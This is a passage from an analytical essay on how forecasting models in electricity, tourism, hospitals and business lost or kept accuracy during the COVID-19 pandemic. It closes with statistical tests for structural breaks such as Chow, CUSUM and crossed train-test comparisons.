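An unchanged neural network could do much worse than the GAM. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 2018 and 2019 data, and in the first half of May 2020 the networks' errors averaged 11.4%, ranging from 6.6% in Boston to 22.7% in France. Errors were larger on weekdays than at weekends. The French figure is seven times the GAM's error over a period that includes the same two weeks. Both models were tested on the same lockdown, so most of the difference must come from how the teams built and trained them. Chen and colleagues compare their networks with a typical pre-pandemic error of 2 to 4%, not with the same networks' error shortly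 before the lockdowns, so some of the 11.4% may have nothing to do with the lockdowns.

A comparison using Portuguese data handles the season better because it can set spring 2020 against spring 2019. Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues (2023, *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting*) forecast the next day's national load in 96 quarter-hour steps. They trained several versions of three types of neural network on data from 2009 to 2017, used 2018 to decide when to stop training, and tested them on 2019. They then retrained the most accurate version of each type on 2009 to 2018 and tested it on 2020. None of the networks used weather data, but all of them received the actual load up to the day before the forecast.

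In 2019 the most accurate network was N-BEATS, a deep stack of simple layers that uses only past load, with a MAPE of 2.00%. The LSTM had a MAPE of 2.09%, and the TCN, which slides filters along the series, had 2.24%. In 2020 most of the networks were less accurate on average, despite an extra year of training data, and errors rose clearly in spring and summer. N-BEATS and the LSTM lost the most accuracy in the lockdown season, while the TCN lost much less.

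Pelekis and colleagues suggest that the TCN lost the least accuracy because it had fitted the old data less closely. That agrees with the French result, where the least accurate model also lost least. But this is weak evidence for choosing a network, because the TCN trailed N-BEATS by only a quarter of a percentage point in 2019, and the test covers one network of each type in one country. The team also picked each network from six versions by its 2019 score. The best score of six is usually partly lucky, so the 2019 errors are somewhat too low and the rise in 2020 is somewhat exaggerated.

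### Forecasts that people corrected

Grid operators publish forecasts made by software that learns from recent days and then adjusted by staff. Obst and colleagues, who work for the electricity company EDF, say that its experts had to correct the GAM's forecasts in the first weeks. Grid operators' published errors therefore measure the accuracy lost by software and staff together, not by an unchanged model.

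PJM, which runs the grid in 13 Midwestern and Mid-Atlantic states and the District of Columbia, began correcting its forecasts at once. On Monday 16 March 2020, it would normally have expected a load of about 100,000 MW. According to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*, it lowered the forecast to 94,500 MW, and the actual load was 95,500 MW. Without the correction, the forecast would have been 4.7% too high instead of 1% too low.

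At first, forecasters could not tell how much of the fall in demand was due to the virus. PJM noted that half the days from 14 to 24 March, including those with the largest dips, had been warmer than usual. *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (Tomich, 2020) describes forecasters comparing weekdays with weekends, holidays and snow days.

*Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations* (Ruan, Wu et al., 2021) compiles day-ahead forecasts from all seven wholesale electricity markets in the United States. The table gives the monthly MAPE for four of them in 2020, with the figure for the same month of 2019 in parentheses. July covers only the first half of the month.

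| Month | California | MISO | PJM | New York | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.4 (2.7) | 2.9 (1.6) | 2.9 (1.9) | 2.3 (2.8) | 3.0 (2.6) |
| April | 3.9 (2.8) | 3.0 (1.3) | 2.8 (2.3) | 2.7 (3.1) | 3.1 (2.6) |
| May | 6.0 (2.7) | 1.7 (1.3) | 2.4 (1.7) | 2.0 (3.2) | 3.1 (2.4) |
| June | 4.3 (4.1) | 2.4 (1.8) | 2.7 (2.0) | 2.4 (3.1) | 2.8 (2.8) |
| July | 3.9 (3.1) | 1.7 (1.6) | 1.8 (2.4) | 2.0 (2.8) | 2.4 (2.6) |

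US forecasts lost an average of about half a percentage point of accuracy in March and April and 0.7 points in May, an overall impact that Ruan and colleagues call rather limited. The French GAM lost 3.4 points in its first month. The difference is partly because French demand fell further than demand in most of the United States, but fresh data and staff corrections also offset much of the loss in the US forecasts.

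MISO estimated the pandemic's effect on load by running its load model with the actual weather and comparing the result with the actual load. The gap approximates the error of an unchanged model without fresh load data. Patton (2020), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, gives the gap as 8% on average since March and up to 10.6% in May. MISO's published forecast error in May was only 1.7%, close to the 1.3% of a year earlier and well below its April figure. For PJM, Bryson (2020), in *Testimony of Mike Bryson, Senior Vice President*, puts the shortfall in daily peaks at 8 to 10% for much of April and 12 to 14% in early May, but PJM's forecast error over all hours fell from 2.8% to 2.4%. Once forecasts draw on recent load, their errors depend more on how fast demand is still changing than on how far it has moved from its old level.

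Operators elsewhere lost more accuracy. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* finds that the Italian operator Terna's average forecast error in northern Italy was roughly four times its normal size, even though Terna could adjust its forecasts. Closures there came early and sharply reduced demand.

### How far to trust the comparison with 2019

In the table, the New York operator's forecasts were more accurate than a year earlier in every month, even though demand fell sharply. Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply*, found the opposite using federal data. The spread of hourly errors was larger in the four weeks after the state's stay-at-home order than in the same weeks of 2019. The choice of measure does not obviously explain the conflict, because lower demand should push percentage errors up, yet the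 percentage errors fell. The two studies may be using different versions of the operator's forecast.

Agdas and Barooah also found larger errors in Florida, where demand had hardly changed. They think the pandemic was the likely cause in both states because errors had been much smaller in January 2020. But January and April differ in weather as well as in lockdowns, so the larger errors in Florida could easily be seasonal.

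They left California out because its forecasts in 2019 were unusually poor, which made 2020 look good by comparison. Chen and colleagues found that the average over-forecast in California rose from 1.28% in April 2019 to 5.39% in April 2020, a fourfold increase, whereas the table shows a rise of about 40%. Chen and colleagues used a random selection of days, while Ruan and colleagues used all of them. For this reason, I would not rely on any single operator's ratio to 2019 and would give more weight to the average over seven markets.

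### Too high, and for how long

Nearly all the errors were over-forecasts. The French models over-predicted, and a MISO director told Tomich in April that "on the way down, we've been overforecasting". On the days that Chen and colleagues sampled, Germany's operators under-forecast by 3.51% in April 2019 and over-forecast by 2.49% in April 2020. The German bias was smaller than a year earlier but had changed sign, which a MAPE would not show.

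Bergman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *The Grid Under Extremes*, examined when California's electricity forecasts were biased. They used week-ahead forecasts because operators can adjust day-ahead forecasts daily, which hides problems sooner. Before the state's stay-at-home order, the forecasts had been either unbiased or too low. They were then too high in each of the five weeks from 16 March to 19 April, mostly between 5 am and 5 pm. Italy, Spain, France and Germany had similar periods of over-prediction, though their lengths differed.

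Bergman and colleagues conclude that updating the models took about five weeks. The forecasts may also have recovered because demand rose back to the predicted levels. Agdas and Barooah found that California's demand had returned to its level before the order by the last week of April, just after the run of over-predictions ended. But the state's day-ahead error peaked in May, at 6.0%, so by then the forecasts probably had large errors in both directions.

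New York and MISO are better evidence that forecasters adjusted. In New York, Agdas and Barooah found that forecast errors had returned to their earlier level by May, although peak demand had not rebounded by the end of that month. MISO's forecast error shrank while the gap in demand was at its widest. Across the seven US markets, the average error matched its 2019 level in June and was below it in early July.

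### What the errors cost

Over-forecasting costs money because the operator orders power plants to be ready and then does not need them. The MISO director told Tomich that these plants "need to be made whole", meaning that the operator covers the costs their sales do not and spreads the bill across its customers. Under-forecasting is more dangerous because the operator may have to find extra plants at short notice to avoid blackouts. In April, MISO's staff worried that they would under-forecast demand when businesses reopened.

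Obst and colleagues describe a high cost to producers and grid operators but give no amount, and the available billing figures do not show a high cost. In MISO, make-whole payments for March to May 2020 came to about $6.5 million each for plants committed a day ahead and plants called on the day. Patton reports that these payments were 33% and 54% lower, respectively, than in spring 2019. The main reasons were low demand and cheap natural gas, which cost 40% less in Chicago than a year before. The payments might have fallen further without the forecast errors. MISO's electricity buyers also did not over-buy at the busiest hour, having bought 98.8% of the load a day ahead, about the same share as in 2019.

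Reliability did not suffer in these markets. CAISO (2020), the California operator, reported that the stay-at-home order had no impact on its grid, and PJM and MISO also saw none. Low demand left plenty of spare capacity, so overestimating demand did little harm.

Errors in forecasts for later years could have cost more, because PJM uses those forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to buy in advance. PJM got permission to replace its January 2020 forecast before an auction for 2021/22, and the new forecast for the summer 2021 peak was 1.6% lower. According to Bryson, the cut for summer 2024 was 0.6%, so in the spring of 2020 PJM expected most, but not all, of the effect on its peaks to fade within four years.

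## Did forecasts in tourism, hospitals and business fail in the same way?

Electricity demand in the hardest-hit countries was about a quarter below normal at its lowest point in 2020. Overnight stays in Portugal fell by more than 60% over the whole year, so tourism is a harsher test of models trained on earlier data. Hospitals are a different kind of test, because the best-documented case concerns deaths after surgery, and the rate of those deaths did not change.

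### Tourism in the Portuguese regions

In a forecasting competition, researchers use several methods to forecast the same series and score them on the same data. *Tourism forecasts after COVID-19* (Mueller and Sobreira, 2024) reports one on regional tourism in Portugal. *Measuring the Impact of Data Anomalies on Tourism Demand Forecasts*, a master's thesis by Müller, reports similar competitions on three series of monthly overnight stays.

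Tourism models rely on the month of the year as load models rely on the day of the week. Portugal's seasonal tourism pattern was stable before the pandemic but not in 2020. Mueller and Sobreira found forecast breakdowns in every method, but some were more severe than others, which changed how the methods ranked. The ranking changed most in the regions that lost the most visitors.

Rankings change where the shock is large because squared errors add up, which also helped to make the French GAM lose more accuracy than ARIMA. Suppose two methods normally have RMSEs of 5 and 6 thousand nights. The shock adds an unrelated error of 50 to the first and 40 to the second, which follows recent months more closely. The RMSEs become 50.2 and 40.4, so the normally better method is now clearly worse. In a region where the shock adds only a tenth as much error, they become 7.1 and 7.2, and the order stays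 the same. A forecaster who picks a method by its 2020 score is therefore mostly choosing it for how well it did in a lockdown. Mueller and Sobreira discuss simple adjustments to the data that reduce this distortion.

Regions with a larger share of domestic visitors had much smaller declines and smaller seasonal shifts. This suggests that the loss of accuracy follows the size of the change in behaviour, although the step from smaller declines to smaller forecast errors is an inference. If a share $s$ of a region's visitors is domestic, and domestic and foreign stays fall by $d$ and $f$, total stays fall by

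$$s\,d + (1-s)\,f .$$

Suppose domestic stays fall by 35% and foreign stays by 75%. A region where 70% of stays were domestic then loses 47% of its stays, and a region where 20% were domestic loses 67%. A forecast of the old number of stays would be 89% too high in the first region and 203% too high in the second.

Domestic tourism also departed from its pre-pandemic pattern. According to CaixaBank Research's *'Annus horribilis' for Portuguese tourism*, residents' overnight stays in July 2021 were 6% higher than in July 2019. In August they were 62% above the 2019 level in Madeira and 40% above it in the Azores. A forecast that repeated the 2019 figure for Madeira would have been 38% too low that August.

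### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, studied models that predict whether a surgical patient will die in hospital. They used AutoML, software that builds and tunes many models automatically, to produce 269 models from 102,666 cases at one Munich university hospital between June 2014 and December 2019. The models ranged from regression to neural networks and could use 2,775 facts known before the operation, such as age, laboratory values and the type of surgery. The researchers then tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April and May. The death rate was 1.0% in both groups, with 49 deaths in the first and 22 in the second.

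The team scored the models with two measures that suit rare outcomes. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all cut-offs for flagging. Random guessing scores the death rate, here 0.01.

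Between the two test periods, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the average AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07. AUPR also depends on how common the outcome is. For example, the AUPR of a model of emergency-department admissions rose during the pandemic because admissions had become more common. In Munich, the death rate was the same in both test periods, so it cannot explain the fall in AUPR.

The researchers also tried giving older data less weight, training on only the last six months of 2019, and rescaling every numerical input to a common mean and spread. None of these changes prevented the loss. Giving older data less weight is a common remedy, but the paper describes an odd version in which the team multiplied the input values themselves by a factor that rose from almost 0 in 2014 to 1 at the end of 2019. This would make a 60-year-old operated on in early 2017 look about 30, rather than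 give that patient less weight. A better version would probably have failed too, because reweighting data from before 2020 can't supply information about a hospital in lockdown. Mobility coefficients in load models had the same problem.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Kagerbauer and colleagues report very small p-values from tests that compare many models before and during the pandemic. But all the models had the same 22 deaths to predict, so if those patients were unusually hard to identify, every model would have looked worse. Using many models therefore gives little evidence of how well they would have predicted another 22 deaths.

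### How can accuracy fall when the death rate does not?

The death rate is an average over all patients, while the AUROC and AUPR depend on how well a model tells patients apart. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the patients and its members die with probability $r_k$, the overall death rate is

$$\bar r = \sum_k w_k r_k .$$

Many combinations of group shares $w_k$ and group risks $r_k$ give the same average risk $\bar r$. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 900 look healthy and die at a rate of 0.5%, while 100 look ill and die at a rate of 5.5%, so ten die. The hospital then postpones operations that can wait, and of the next 1,000 patients, 800 look healthy and 200 look ill. Ten die again. At the old risks 15 would have died, so at least one risk must have changed. If healthy-looking patients still die at 0.5%, ill-looking ones now die at 3%. The old model flags twice as many patients,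 but about as many of them die as before.

Accuracy can also fall when patients become more alike, even if the risk for a patient with given characteristics doesn't change. This is a pure predictor shift. If every patient had a 1% risk of dying, for example, ten in 1,000 would still die, but no model could rank them by risk.

Kagerbauer and colleagues consider predictor shift the most likely cause in Munich. The steady death rate there does not show that the probabilities of death were unchanged, although they take it as evidence of this. If patients looked riskier than before but died at the same rate, the risk of death for patients with the same predictor values had probably fallen.

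Data from the same hospital point weakly in that direction. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, 2023) trained models on cases up to March 2020 and followed the hospital to October 2021. One model used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. With a fixed cut-off, it flagged about 8% of patients before the pandemic and 11% in April and May 2020. Before the pandemic, 8.6% of flagged patients and 0.3% of the others died. At those rates, about 28 patients would have died in the first wave, compared with the actual 22. The model overestimated risk, much as load models overestimated load, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of six deaths.

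Changes in the inputs may explain this. Between early 2020 and the first wave, the share of patients for whom staff had ordered blood rose from 31% to 38%, and the median number of consultations before surgery rose from two to three. Staff decide on both, so if they began ordering blood or requesting consultations more readily, each order or request would be weaker evidence that a patient was in danger. Neither study tested this explanation.

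Other inputs changed without making the models less accurate. The share of patients whom anaesthetists placed in the third grade of general health, severe illness, rose from 19.6% in the training years to 25.2% in early 2020 and 26.2% in the first wave. Most of that rise happened while the models still performed well. Kagerbauer and colleagues compared the first wave with the whole training period, so the significant differences they found include changes that happened before the pandemic.

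### What retraining did in Munich

Andonov and colleagues also built a second XGBoost model whose data included the first wave. The table compares it with the old one.

| Period | Deaths | Old model: AUROC, AUPR | With first-wave data: AUROC, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave (April–May 2020) | 22 | 0.914, 0.074 | – |
| June–September 2020 | 61 | 0.931, 0.150 | 0.907, 0.052 |
| Second wave (October 2020–May 2021) | 125 | 0.944, 0.177 | 0.942, 0.174 |
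| June–October 2021 | 65 | 0.944, 0.118 | 0.937, 0.136 |

The old model had scored 0.951 and 0.144 on held-out patients from before the pandemic. It lost accuracy in the first wave, then regained most of it without an update. The retrained model did worse than the old one in the summer of 2020 and about as well afterwards. Andonov and colleagues conclude that updating too early can do damage when a change is temporary.

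The first wave probably does not explain all of that loss of accuracy, though, because it made up only 2% of the second model's training data. The team also retuned the settings and split the patients differently, and the second model used 275 inputs instead of 587. The retrained neural network was more clearly a worse model, because its AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.877 even on held-out patients who nearly all came from before the pandemic.

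### Hospital models that kept their accuracy

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, obtained a very different result at two other German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. For each hospital they trained separate models for delirium, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and acute kidney injury, using data up to 2017 in Nürtingen and up to 2018 in Bad Oeynhausen. They then tested the unchanged models year by year up to 2021. The table gives the AUROC.

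| Hospital and condition | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen: kidney injury | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.907 |
| Nürtingen: delirium | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.962 |
| Nürtingen: sepsis | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Bad Oeynhausen: kidney injury | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.914 |
| Bad Oeynhausen: delirium | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.936 |
| Bad Oeynhausen: sepsis | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 |

No difference between any two years was statistically significant. These models had an easier task than the Munich ones, because the team scored them at the end of each hospital stay, when nearly all the laboratory values and notes were available. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correct alerts may have come after the illness began. Recognising a kidney injury from a complete record depends much less on how the hospital is organised than predicting before an operation whether the patient will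 die.

Alert rates from the same models did change in Nürtingen, where the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. AUROC does not capture this because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. If every score rises together, the ranking stays the same while more scores cross the alert threshold. The increase in alerts had begun before the pandemic, and the team links it to patient records that contained more observations each year. In Bad Oeynhausen the records also grew, but alert rates stayed flat.

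The comparison between conditions is more informative, because the hospitals, the years and the method were the same. The predicted probabilities for kidney injury continued to match the observed frequencies at both hospitals. The sepsis predictions drifted at both, and the delirium predictions drifted in Nürtingen. The team identified kidney injury by applying fixed criteria to the patient's data, but took sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. They suspect that changes in coding habits caused the drift, which would mean that the labels changed and not the illnesses. They did not test this, but they did rule out small sample size and low incidence as explanations, because kidney-injury data cut down to a smaller sample or a lower incidence still showed no drift.

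### Instacart and the banks

The most quoted business failure is that of Instacart's model for predicting whether each item will be on the shelf. Instacart is an American company whose shoppers collect customers' groceries from ordinary stores. *How COVID-19 has infected AI models* (Deshpande, 2020), a software company's blog post, reports that the model was right 93% of the time until March 2020, when its accuracy fell to 61%.

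The figures come from Vanian (2020), *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, a Fortune newsletter of 9 June. They describe how many items shoppers find at a store, though the newsletter also refers to accuracy. Instacart's technology chief gave nearly the same numbers in Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados*, saying the "found rate" was usually above 90% before the pandemic and 60% in late March. Instacart's blog also reported a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found at the beginning of March.

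The found rate can fall without any prediction error. If a model correctly gives an item a 95% chance of being in stock in February and a 60% chance in March, shoppers will find it 95% of the time in February and 60% in March. Instacart could also raise the rate by hiding items that might be out of stock. The fall from 93% to 61% therefore combines empty shelves, model error and the company's choice of what to offer.

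Some of the drop was model error. In a later account, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, Instacart says that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened because the model could not keep up with stock levels, but it does not say by how much. Vanian reports that the company cut its training data from several weeks to at most ten days and rescored items every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%, but restocked shelves would also have raised it, so the recovery does not measure how well the update worked.

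The evidence from banks is broader but less specific. In a Bank of England survey from August 2020, about 35% of banks said that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, 2021, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*), so about nine banks reported harm.

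The survey recorded whether an effect was small or large, but not error rates. It also covered all of a bank's machine learning, from money-laundering checks to customer enquiries, so the answers do not show which models suffered. Bholat and colleagues think the likely causes were rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone payments, and add that traditional models needed recalibrating as well. Forbearance could break a credit model because job losses would no longer show up as missed payments. The survey took place five months after the first lockdown, when many loan losses could not yet have appeared.

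### Italian incomes in 2020 and 2021

Estimates of Italian municipal income appeared to stay accurate during the pandemic. Giannini (2026), in *Nowcasting Italian Municipal Income with Nightlights*, estimated each municipality's yearly taxable income from satellite measurements of its lights at night. Official figures arrive 12 to 18 months late, so an early estimate would be useful. He trained the models on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested them on 2020 and 2021. The best model, a small neural network with a memory of earlier years, had a median error of 1.07 million euros, about 4% of the income of the median municipality.

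The network's 4% error was large relative to normal variation, because a municipality's income changes little from one year to the next. Repeating the previous year's income gave a median error of 1.30 million euros. In the median municipality, the network's error was 1.2 times the standard deviation of income over the eight training years. Across all municipalities, the network explained only 5% of the variation in the test data.

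The network's forecasts also did not reflect the shock. For every municipality, in both years, it predicted an income above the 2012–2019 average. It predicted that Rome's 2020 income would be 1.3 standard deviations above the city's average, but the actual income was half a standard deviation below.

Giannini did not test the models on a year before 2020, so we cannot tell whether they lost accuracy. The network's error was larger in 2021 than in 2020, so there is no sign that the lockdown year was especially hard to predict. But the lights had always been weakly correlated with a town's income over time (the median within municipalities was 0.10), so the pandemic could not weaken the relationship much. Like the French ARIMA model, the network could look robust because its ordinary errors were already large.

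### What the failures and the survivals had in common

The models that clearly failed, like the load models, relied on predictors that stood in for people's habits or decisions. August stood in for the arrival of foreign holidaymakers, and an order for blood stood in for a doctor's judgement. The kidney-injury models stayed most accurate, and the outcome they predict is based on measurements of the patient's body.

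The two groups also differ in the length of their test periods, which could account for much of the difference between the hospital studies. The Munich researchers tested April and May 2020 separately, while Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tested whole calendar years. In Munich, those two months contributed about one in eight of the year's surgical deaths, if deaths in the second wave were spread evenly over its months. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 in so small a group would lower the yearly figure by well under 0.01, less than the change in the Nürtingen sepsis model between 2019 and 2020. The models at the two other hospitals could therefore have been less accurate that spring without the yearly figures showing it.

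The size of the fall in the outcome is a useful guide to how much accuracy the models lost in tourism and electricity, where they forecast a total, but not in Munich. The Munich models had to distinguish between patients, and they lost accuracy even though the death rate did not change. A hospital that monitored only the number of deaths would have missed the problem. It would have needed to monitor the share of patients flagged, which rose within weeks, and the share of flagged patients who died.

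## How can one test whether the dependence has changed, and does a change always cost accuracy?

The Munich researchers could not establish whether the hospital's patients had changed, or whether patients with the same characteristics now faced a different risk of dying. Larger forecast errors are not enough to tell which had happened, because errors also grow when the noise grows or predictors take unfamiliar values. Statisticians use separate tests for changes in the dependence and in forecast accuracy, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions on the same data.

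### A break at a known date

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow proposed the simplest test of whether the dependence has changed. The forecaster chooses the date of the suspected break in advance and fits the same model three times: to the data before that date, to the data after it, and to all the data. If the dependence has not changed, the single model fitted to all the data fits almost as well as the two separate models do.

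Let $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_p$ be the residual sums of squares of the three fits, meaning the sum of the squared gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ observations in the two periods and $k$ parameters in the model,

$$F = \frac{(S_p - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1+S_2)/(n_1+n_2-2k)} .$$

The numerator is the extra unexplained variation per parameter from fitting a single line to both periods. The denominator estimates the variance of the noise.

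Suppose a forecaster fits a level and a slope relating weekly load to cold, using 52 weeks on each side of a lockdown. Separate fits to the two years leave residual sums of squares of 90 and 110, and a pooled fit to all 104 weeks leaves 260. Then $F = (60/2)/(200/100) = 15$. If the dependence were the same in both years, $F$ would exceed about 3.1 in only 5% of samples, so the forecaster concludes that it changed.

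An equivalent form of the test also shows what moved. The forecaster fits one regression to all the data and adds an indicator $D$, equal to 0 before the date and 1 after it:

$$y_t = a + b\,h_t + c\,D_t + d\,D_t h_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

Testing whether $c$ and $d$ are both zero gives the same $F$. In the simplified country, where the line moved from $40 + 1.0h$ to $34 + 1.2h$, the estimates would be near $c = -6$ and $d = 0.2$.

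The threshold of 3.1 assumes that the noise is equally large in both periods and independent from week to week. The first assumption looks reasonable in this example, since the noise variances are $90/50 = 1.8$ and $110/50 = 2.2$. The second usually fails for load, because a forecast that is too high today tends to be too high tomorrow. If half of each error carries over to the next observation, the average of many errors has three times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. For a level shift, an $F$ of 15 is then equivalent to only about 5, and an $F$ of 6 to about 2, which is below the threshold. Modern software can correct for this, but the forecaster has to select the correction.

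The date must also come from outside the data, as the dates of the lockdown announcements did in 2020. If someone instead picks the date where the errors look worst, a test at the 5% level will find "breaks" in pure noise much more than 5% of the time.

### Unknown dates and running checks

Donald Andrews showed in the 1990s how to test for a break whose date is unknown. The forecaster computes $F$ at every possible date except those near the two ends of the sample and keeps the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the threshold has to rise, from 3.1 to about 5.9 with two parameters and 15% of the sample left out at each end. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron (1998) extended the test to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method picks the dates that minimise the total residual sum of squares, and it adds another break only if that reduces the sum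 significantly. This suits 2020 and 2021, when closures, reopenings and new closures may each have changed the dependence.

Leaving out the ends of the sample is a problem in an emergency, when forecasters need to detect recent breaks. With five years of data, the 15% left out at each end is nine months, so a forecaster who ran the test in June 2020 could not have detected a break that occurred in March.

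A running test avoids this problem. The best known is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. The forecaster divides each day's error by the standard deviation of the noise and adds up the results. While the model holds, positive and negative errors cancel and the sum stays near zero. After a level shift, the sum drifts steadily away from zero, and the forecaster raises the alarm when it crosses a boundary that widens with time.

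With 100 days of errors and a shock after day 50, the usual 5% boundary for the running sum of errors, measured in standard deviations, is about 19 at the shock and rises by 0.19 a day. If the old forecast becomes 6 GW too high and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 GW, the sum grows by 3 a day and crosses the boundary on the seventh day after the shock. A model that uses yesterday's load corrects part of its error, which delays the alarm. In the earlier example, where the error settles at 1.8 GW, the alarm comes only on day 22 after the shock. A changed slope that leaves the average error at zero may never trigger the alarm. A sum of squared errors would detect it, but that sum also responds to an increase in noise.

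Forecasters can also re-estimate the coefficients on a moving window, say the latest 60 days, and plot them over time. The plot is easy to read and easy to misread. Suppose lockdown lowers load by 6 GW and leaves the slope at exactly 1 GW per degree. Halfway through the change, the window holds 30 cold days from before the lockdown, averaging 15 degrees of cold, and 30 milder days from after it, averaging 5. If cold has a standard deviation of 3 degrees within each half, the estimated slope is

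$$1 + 6 \times \frac{0.25 \times 10}{9 + 25} = 1.44 .$$

The plot would show the response to cold rising by 44% and then falling back, even though the actual response never changed. This happens because the regression attributes part of the closures' effect to the warmer weather that arrived with them.

### Too few weeks, and only one season

The number of days since a shock limits any test for a change. The standard error of a slope is about $\sigma_\varepsilon / (\sigma_h \sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\sigma_h$ is that of cold over the $n$ days after the break. Suppose there are eight weeks of daily data, the noise is 2 GW and the true change in slope is 0.2. If cold varies with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the standard error is 0.053, and the change is easy to detect because it is nearly four times as large. In a spring with steady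 weather and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the standard error is 0.13, and an estimated change of 0.2 could well be due to chance. Failing to reject in May 2020 was therefore poor evidence that the response to cold had stayed the same.

With only a few days of data from the new period, a forecaster cannot fit the model to that period separately. Andrews's 2003 test instead compares the new period with the old data. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) explain the procedure in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*. The forecaster computes a statistic from the errors in the short new period, then computes the same statistic for every stretch of equal length in the stable past. If the new value exceeds 95% of the old ones, the forecaster rejects stability at the 5% level. A forecaster with 200 ordinary weeks of data could have run this test after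 one week of lockdown. A rejection would show that something unusual happened that week, but not which coefficient changed.

Adding observations from the same season does not help the test distinguish a change in the dependence from a seasonal error in the model. A load model that handles spring holidays badly will produce a significant break on 16 March in any year. The forecaster can check for this by running the same test with a false break in March 2019. If $F$ is 6 in the ordinary spring and 15 in the lockdown spring, only the excess is evidence of a lockdown effect. The forecaster can also wait until the new period contains a full year, so that the test covers every season. But this assumes that a single new dependence held all year, which is doubtful because the months after March 2020 included several rounds of closing and reopening.

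### The crossed comparison

Neural networks and tree-based models have no short list of coefficients to test, so the forecaster can instead train one model on data from before the shock and another on data from after it, then score both on both periods, using days that neither was trained on. The table gives the RMSE in the simplified country for two shocks. Cold averages 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 5 in both periods, and the noise starts at 2 GW.

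| Model trained on | New line: tested before | New line: tested after | More noise: tested before | More noise: tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days before the shock | 2.0 GW | 4.6 GW | 2.0 GW | 3.0 GW |
| Days after the shock | 4.6 GW | 2.0 GW | 2.0 GW | 3.0 GW |

The old model becomes less accurate after either shock. Comparing the two models within each column distinguishes the shocks, because both models are tested on the same days, with the same weather and noise. Each model is more accurate on the period it was trained on if the line has moved, but the two are equally accurate on both periods if only the noise has grown, from 2 to 3 GW.

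The new model's error on the old days, in the bottom-left cell, distinguishes a changed dependence from a gap in the old training data. If a model trained on 2020 data with a measure of workplace attendance also forecasts 2019 well, one rule covers both periods, and the old training data just lacked days with empty offices.

Most published tests train models on earlier data and score them on later data, but not the reverse. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2022) trains models on data up to a given point and scores them on every later period. It contrasts this with the common practice of splitting all the data at random, which puts patients from every year in both the training and test sets. A random split of 2019 and 2020 data would train the model on some lockdown days and hide much of the loss in accuracy.

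The two training sets must also be comparable. The load study by Chen and colleagues covers one column of a crossed comparison, because it scored networks trained before and during the pandemic on the same fortnight in May 2020. The older network was more accurate in seven regions, but this may not mean that the old dependence still held there, because the newer network had far less training data. A fairer test would train the older network on only the same eleven weeks of 2019, so that both networks have equally little data.

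### Has a predictor become more important?

Researchers also track how much a model relies on each predictor. They commonly shuffle a predictor's values among the days and measure how much the mean squared error rises. A larger rise means the model relies more on that predictor.

Permutation importance changes when the dependence changes, but it can also change when the dependence stays the same. If load rises by $\beta$ for each degree of cold, shuffling the cold values adds $2\beta^2\sigma_h^2$ to the mean squared error, where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of cold. With a slope of 1 GW per degree and a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the increase is 50 GW². In a settled spring with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, it is 8 GW². The measured importance of temperature would fall by 84% even though each degree of cold still added 1 GW. Importance can also shift between predictors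 that carry similar information, such as yesterday's load and last week's, just because the training sample is different.

It helps to plot the predictors' values next to their importance. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* does this, measuring importance by the size of each coefficient in a logistic regression. A longer version, *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), applies these plots to COVID-19 records from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Models trained around June 2021 had the largest later fall in AUROC, which coincided with a change in the patients' ages and home states. This timing suggests a predictor shift, but the dependence may have changed too.

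### Comparing days with the same predictor values

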